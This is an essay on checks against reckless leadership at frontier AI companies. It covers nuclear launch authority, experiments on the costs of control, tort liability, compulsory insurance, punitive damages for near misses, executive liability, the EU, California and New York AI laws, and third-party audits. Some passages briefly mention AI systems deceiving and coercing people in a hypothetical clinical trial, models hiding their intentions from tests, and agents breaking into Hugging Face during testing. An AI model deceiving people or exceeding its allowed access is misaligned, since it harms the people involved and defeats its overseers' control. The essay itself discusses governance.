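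Suppose each of two officers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying to launch without orders. If they act independently, the chance that both try is 1 in a million. But either officer can also block a genuine order. If each has a 1 percent chance of failing to carry one out, the chance that the order fails roughly doubles, from 1 percent with one officer to 2 percent with two.

The US president can order a nuclear launch by confirming his identity with a code, and neither Congress nor the secretary of defense has to agree. He still needs crews to carry out the order, but they can check only whether it is authentic, not whether it is justified. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him.

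General Robert Kehler, a former commander of US nuclear forces, told a Senate committee in 2017 that officers are allowed to refuse an illegal order. When a senator asked what would happen after a refusal, Kehler said he did not know exactly. A refusal would depend on a few officers quickly deciding that the president was breaking the law.

The main argument for letting one person decide whether to launch nuclear weapons is speed, since an enemy missile could arrive in half an hour or less. That argument does not apply when nobody has attacked. For such cases, the scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed in 2018 that the secretary of defense should certify that the order is genuine and the attorney general that it is legal. The president appoints both officials, so they would not be fully independent, but he would have to persuade them or take the time to replace them.

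AI companies have started to divide authority in a similar way, with the same weakness at the top. Anthropic requires two people to authorize access to the weights of some of its models. That can stop a lone thief, but it offers much less protection against an executive who can tell both people what to do. A second approval is also easier to justify for releasing an AI model than for firing a missile in retaliation, because delaying a release by a week rarely causes deaths.

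### Should institutions assume the worst of everyone?

David Hume gave the classic argument for such rules in his 1741 essay *Of the Independency of Parliament*. He wrote that in designing a constitution's checks, "every man ought to be supposed a knave" who acts only from private interest. He did not believe people were like that, and found it strange that a maxim could be true in politics but "false in fact". He explained this partly by arguing that people behave worse in groups. Concern for honor restrains a person acting alone, but someone who serves his party's interest can count on its approval, whatever outsiders think.

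Following Hume's advice, a company would give its chief executive only as much unchecked power as it could safely give the worst person likely to hold the post. It would not need to judge whether the current executive was callous, which personality screening does badly. The same limits would restrain a sincere but self-deceived leader, and they would still apply to the next one.

The economist Bruno Frey objected in 1997 that a constitution for knaves can drive out civic virtue. People who act well because they think it right may stop if others treat them as cheats. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied late pickups at ten Israeli day-care centers. After six of the centers introduced a small fine, their late pickups roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centers dropped the fine. Parents had apparently come to see lateness as a service they could buy.

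Falk and Kosfeld (2006) tested the effect of distrust more directly, in *The Hidden Costs of Control*. One player had 120 points and could give any number of them to a second player, who received double. The second player could first impose a minimum gift. When the minimum was 5 points, players gave about 12 on average if their partner imposed it and about 25 if not. At a minimum of 20 the difference almost disappeared, because the rule forced the selfish players to give more. A weak control therefore did the most damage, since it showed distrust but raised the selfish players' gifts only slightly.

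Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the experiment with 476 people. They also found that some players gave less when their partners controlled them, but the loss was usually too small to outweigh the benefit of control. Both teams studied people playing for modest sums, who differ in many ways from an executive deciding whether to release a dangerous model.

A strict rule might be worth adopting even if it causes a real loss of goodwill. In the earlier example, one leader in ten was bad, and the risk of catastrophe was 20 percent under a bad leader and 5 percent under a decent one. Suppose the rule halves the risk under bad leaders but makes decent leaders resentful and less careful. The total risk still falls unless the risk under decent leaders rises above about 6.1 percent. If bad leaders were rarer, a smaller increase in risk under decent leaders would make the rule harmful.

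People's reactions to a rule also depend on how it is imposed. In another version of their experiment, Falk and Kosfeld set the minimum themselves, and players did not hold back as they had when a partner chose to impose it. A board that requires a second signature only for one chief executive's decisions tells her that it doubts her. She has less reason to take offense at a rule that applies to the head of every company.

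## Liability, law and outside audits

Courts and legislatures can bind every company at once, including those whose directors and employees have failed to restrain a leader. They can, for example, make companies pay for the harm they cause. Otherwise, a company keeps the profit from a risky product while other people bear much of the danger. The law professor Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, calls this the core policy problem of frontier AI and considers liability the most direct answer.

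Liability can lead a company's leader to take precautions even if he doesn't care about the potential victims. Suppose a $60 million precaution would cut the yearly chance of a $20 billion accident from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. If the company had to pay for the whole accident, the precaution would save it an average of $100 million a year in damages. That is more than the precaution costs, so a leader who cared only about profit would take it.

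### Damage beyond what a company can pay

A court can't collect money that a company doesn't have. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, pointed out that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. Let *c* be the cost of a precaution, Δ*p* the amount by which it lowers the chance of a disaster, *D* the damage and *A* the company's assets. The precaution is worth its cost to society if

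$$c < \Delta p \times D$$

but a selfish leader will take it only if

$$c < \Delta p \times \min(D, A)$$

Suppose a $2 billion precaution would cut the yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Society gains $50 billion on average. But a company with $100 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so the precaution reduces its expected liability by only $0.5 billion, and a purely selfish leader skips it. He would pay at most $0.5 billion to halve the risk of any disaster costing $100 billion or more, including one that would kill everyone.

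The other $49.5 billion of benefit goes to people who could never collect compensation. A leader who gave their losses 4 percent of the weight he gives his company's would value the precaution at about $2.5 billion and take it. Whether he cares about strangers therefore changes his decision here, although it made no difference with the $20 billion accident. This is why moral character matters most where the law cannot make a company compensate the people it harms.

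Limited assets also affect whether a company enters a dangerous business. In Shavell's example, an electric utility worth $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the utility can lose only what it owns.

### Negligence and strict liability

Victims in the United States usually have to prove negligence, which *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies as a major shortcoming of current law. Under strict liability, a company pays even if it took reasonable care. American courts already apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI to two such activities, blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger.

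Shavell found that limited assets weaken strict liability more than they weaken negligence. Under a negligence rule, a company that took the $2 billion precaution would escape liability altogether if a court regarded the precaution as reasonable care. That would save the company 1 percent of $100 billion, or $1 billion, which is twice what it would save under strict liability. The selfish leader would still refuse to spend $2 billion, but if the precaution cost $0.8 billion, he would take it under the negligence rule and not under strict liability.

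Weil favors strict liability for other reasons. A company can usually avoid a finding of negligence by following established safety practices, but nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. A company that must pay for every accident has a reason to look for better methods. Strict liability would also spare courts from deciding what reasonable care means in a highly technical field. These are good arguments for accidents a company can afford, but neither strict liability nor negligence is enough by itself for a $10 trillion disaster.

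### Compulsory insurance

Companies that can't pay for the harm they might cause have little reason to insure against it. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 might cause a $100,000 loss. Seven-tenths of the premium for full coverage would pay for losses that person would never have to bear. A legislature can require insurance anyway. If the insurer charges more for riskier conduct, the company pays for the danger before anyone is hurt.

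Texas imposed this requirement on oil and gas drillers in 2001. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that it substantially improved small drillers' environmental records. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), small drillers broke water-protection rules noticeably less often afterward, and those with the worst records left the business. Large drillers, which could already pay for the damage they caused, did not change.

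Insurance can also make companies more careless, because the insurer will pay for their accidents. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) concludes that compulsory coverage tends to improve care if insurers can observe a company's precautions, and to weaken it if they can't. An insurer can easily check a driller's history of violations, but would find it harder to judge whether an AI developer's tests would reveal a model that was hiding its intentions.

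For the largest AI companies, the limit on available coverage is a bigger problem. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) put that limit at about $20 billion for any company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay that much themselves, so in this respect they resemble the large Texas drillers. Some smaller developers could not have paid it in 2025, though Anthropic has since raised $81 billion. In the $10 trillion disaster example, $20 billion of coverage would add at most $0.1 billion to what the company saves by taking the precaution.

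Trout still expects insurance to help in other ways. Founders tend to be overconfident, and an insurer with its own money at stake may be less so. Insurers can also pay for research that no single developer wants to fund, as American car insurers did when they set up an institute to test vehicle safety. But insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers, or helped clients avoid liability through superficial compliance. Trout therefore wants a single insurer that covers only catastrophes, ideally one the developers own jointly. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the answer but did not fund the study.

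Congress has required the nuclear industry to carry insurance since 1957, when it also capped the industry's liability. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) recommends a similar arrangement for AI, with strict but limited liability. Weil objects that a cap leaves the public to bear the worst outcomes. He leaves open whether the bargain was good for nuclear power, where regulators at least know how to keep plants safe, but he rejects it for frontier AI, where nobody knows what rules would keep it safe.

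*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that a government instead charge developers a premium for risks that no private insurer will cover. In the same example, a premium equal to the expected damage would be $100 billion a year without the precaution and $50 billion with it, so the selfish leader would spend $2 billion to save $50 billion. But even the lower premium would take half the company's assets in a year, so the company would probably have to give up the project. That would be the right outcome if the premium was accurate and the project's benefits to everyone were smaller than the risk. Nobody can yet calculate such a premium with any confidence, and a government couldn't compensate anyone for extinction either.

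### Damages for near misses

Weil proposes making companies pay for catastrophes that almost happened. He imagines an AI system running a clinical trial that deceives and coerces people into taking a dangerous drug. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk was

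$$0.002 \times \$1\ \text{trillion} = \$2\ \text{billion}$$

so each participant would receive an extra $20 million in punitive damages. The company can pay this, whereas it could never have paid for the catastrophe.

American courts would have to change their practice considerably. They normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which victims of AI accidents could seldom prove. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and in Weil's example they are 200 times as large. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could relax the requirement to prove malice or recklessness, and he cites some precedents for high multiples. He answers the objection about the 0.2 percent by arguing that regulators have to estimate the same risks, and that a jury would at least have seen how the system failed.

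The proposal also depends on near misses happening before a catastrophe. If only one in ten equally dangerous systems failed in a small way that led to a lawsuit, a company would expect to pay $200 million for each system it released, a tenth of the expected harm. The award would have to be $20 billion for the expected payment to equal the expected harm. Weil accepts that liability works badly if near misses are unlikely, or if the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents do little to prevent large ones.

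Large damage awards would also give companies a reason to hide near misses. If each break-in that Anthropic found in its own test records in 2026 could have cost it billions, its lawyers might have advised it not to search them. A legislature could weaken this incentive by lowering damages for companies that report their own accidents.

### Holding executives personally liable

A company's leader usually doesn't pay its damages, and shareholders and lenders bear most of the cost of a bankruptcy. Criminal law can punish the leader, but prosecutors often have to prove what the leader knew or intended. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) argues that often no individual at an AI company intends or foresees the harm, because it results from many people's work. He favors an Australian approach in which courts infer a company's state of mind from its systems and policies. A company that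 never tested its products properly could then be guilty of recklessness even if no executive was. This would make the company easier to punish, but it would put less pressure on the person in charge.

The American "responsible corporate officer" doctrine can make individual executives criminally liable for their companies' violations. In *United States v. Park* (1975), federal inspectors had found rats in a Baltimore warehouse of the supermarket chain Acme Markets and written to the company's president, John Park. He left the problem to subordinates he trusted, and inspectors later found rats there again. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent the violation and failed to do so. Prosecutors did not have to prove that he intended or knew of the violation, though an executive can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent it.

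Park's fine was $250. Under the same doctrine, two executives of an Iowa egg company were each sentenced to three months in prison after its eggs made thousands of people ill. But prosecutors rarely use the doctrine, and mainly in food and drug cases. There is little evidence about how much more careful it has made executives.

Britain introduced a broader system for senior bank managers in 2016, after the financial crisis. Each manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can punish that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. This makes it harder for managers to blame one another when many people contributed to a failure.

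In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower, but he kept his job. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, about £82,000 after a badly managed move to a new computer system locked customers out of their accounts. When the Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated the accountability regime for senior managers in 2020, most of the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved behavior. The firms were giving their opinions to their own regulator, so their answers are weak evidence that managers take fewer dangerous risks.

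A similar rule could make one executive at each AI company criminally responsible for deciding that a model is safe to release. The threat of prison would still matter to that executive even if the company were insolvent or insured. But it might discourage careful people from taking the job and leave it to those who worry less. Neither prison nor fines can deter a leader who thinks a catastrophe would leave nobody to prosecute him.

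### What AI laws ask of leaders

A regulator can fine a company for breaking safety rules before anyone is hurt, which is an advantage over damages. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce the risks of large-scale harm and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

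For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion. A leader who could save €2 billion by skipping a required precaution would still gain €500 million for the company, even if he was certain to be caught. The Commission's power to have a model restricted or withdrawn is a greater threat, because the company could lose all its European sales.

American state laws rely mostly on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report critical incidents to the state. It also protects some whistleblowers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but generally gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. New York's legislature first passed a bill that would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable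 risk of critical harm, but the final act relies on safety plans, reports and fines instead.

At the White House on September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that no court can enforce. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

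| Arrangement | Who learns what | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission can demand documents and test models | The Commission, by having a model restricted or withdrawn |
| California's SB 53 | The public sees safety policies, and the state receives incident reports | The company |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same, with faster incident reports | The company |
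| White House accord | An outside auditor and a committee of directors review the company's controls | The company |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders should see what employees see | The company |

Except in Europe, these arrangements give outsiders information but leave the decision with the company. A court, customer or director who is willing to act can still use that information to restrain a leader. The power to block a release also has limits, because a model can do harm before it is released. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

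Audits could reveal dangers that a company has missed or concealed, and Illinois will require them from 2028. The accuracy of an audit depends heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, an experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories hired their own auditors, who reported that 7 percent of the factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, when 59 percent did. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. Those auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories they visited polluted less.

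Auditing an AI model is harder than measuring smoke because experts don't agree on what makes a model safe. But the same safeguards would remove an auditor's most obvious reason to please the company. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit don't fully have these safeguards, because they depend on the companies for access.

### Whom experts hold responsible

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts who should deal with the dangers of AI. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts rated seven groups from 1 to 5 on 24 risks.

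For nearly every risk, the median expert gave developers of general-purpose AI a 4 or 5 for responsibility, and mostly gave governments, regulators and standards bodies the same. The experts rated users and the affected public as the most vulnerable but at most moderately responsible. They rated companies that supply chips, data and computing power as among the least vulnerable, with relatively little responsibility. Saeri and colleagues see a moral hazard in this pattern, since the people best placed to prevent the harm will not suffer most of it.

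The experts rated organizations, not their leaders. "Responsibility" combined the duty to act, the ability to act and having contributed to the harm, so a government could score highly because it can pass laws, even if it had done nothing wrong.

The experts also gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as before. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, but a financial loss of $100 billion also counted, which is far smaller than a society-wide disaster. They put the chance of a catastrophe from competition between developers at about 17 percent, falling to about 7 percent if companies and governments took practical, cost-effective measures. That suggests the experts thought the pressure to race could be reduced. But Saeri and colleagues did not specify the measures, and the estimates are opinions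 about the future.

### The case against more law

Opponents of further regulation argue, as Mark Zuckerberg did in September, that companies already have enough reason to be careful. Trout's review of the economic research partly supports them. When a product injures its buyers, lost sales and a damaged reputation often provide much of the deterrence that liability would. The argument is much weaker for rare disasters that hurt bystanders.

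A second objection is that law slows useful technology. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that in the 1980s, uncertainty about lawsuits made it hard for American vaccine makers, doctors and day-care providers to get insurance. It adds that most cases end in dismissal or a settlement, so courts rarely establish the facts or set a precedent that companies could follow. Rules that prevent one kind of harm can also leave people exposed to a worse one. Weil himself says that safety rules almost entirely stifled nuclear power in the United States, though it has proved much safer than coal.

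Weil replies that liability, properly applied, discourages a project only when its risks exceed its benefits, and that governments can subsidize research with wide benefits. The first claim depends on courts estimating the risks reasonably well. Damages set ten times too high will stop good projects, while damages ten times too low will hardly affect bad ones. Delay is also easier to correct than an irreversible disaster, which is a reason to accept some delay when experts disagree about the danger.

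Regulated companies may also come to control their regulators. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's employees certify much of the 737 MAX, and the US Bureau of Mines let Ethyl approve what the bureau published about leaded gasoline. Both agencies failed because they depended on the companies they were supposed to check. AI companies hold even more of the relevant knowledge than those companies did, and the largest could welcome expensive rules that their smaller competitors can't afford. Random assignment of auditors and public funding would reduce dependence on the companies, and private lawsuits would give victims recourse if a regulator failed to act.

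National laws also have less force over competitors abroad. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, particularly the United States and China, would enforce each other's judgments, but he doubts it is feasible. He also expects private liability to break down if governments take over AI development. A head of state can change the law or appoint the people who enforce it, and in 2024 the US Supreme Court gave former presidents immunity from prosecution for acts within their core constitutional powers. Fines, audits and lawsuits therefore restrain chief executives much better than they restrain rulers.
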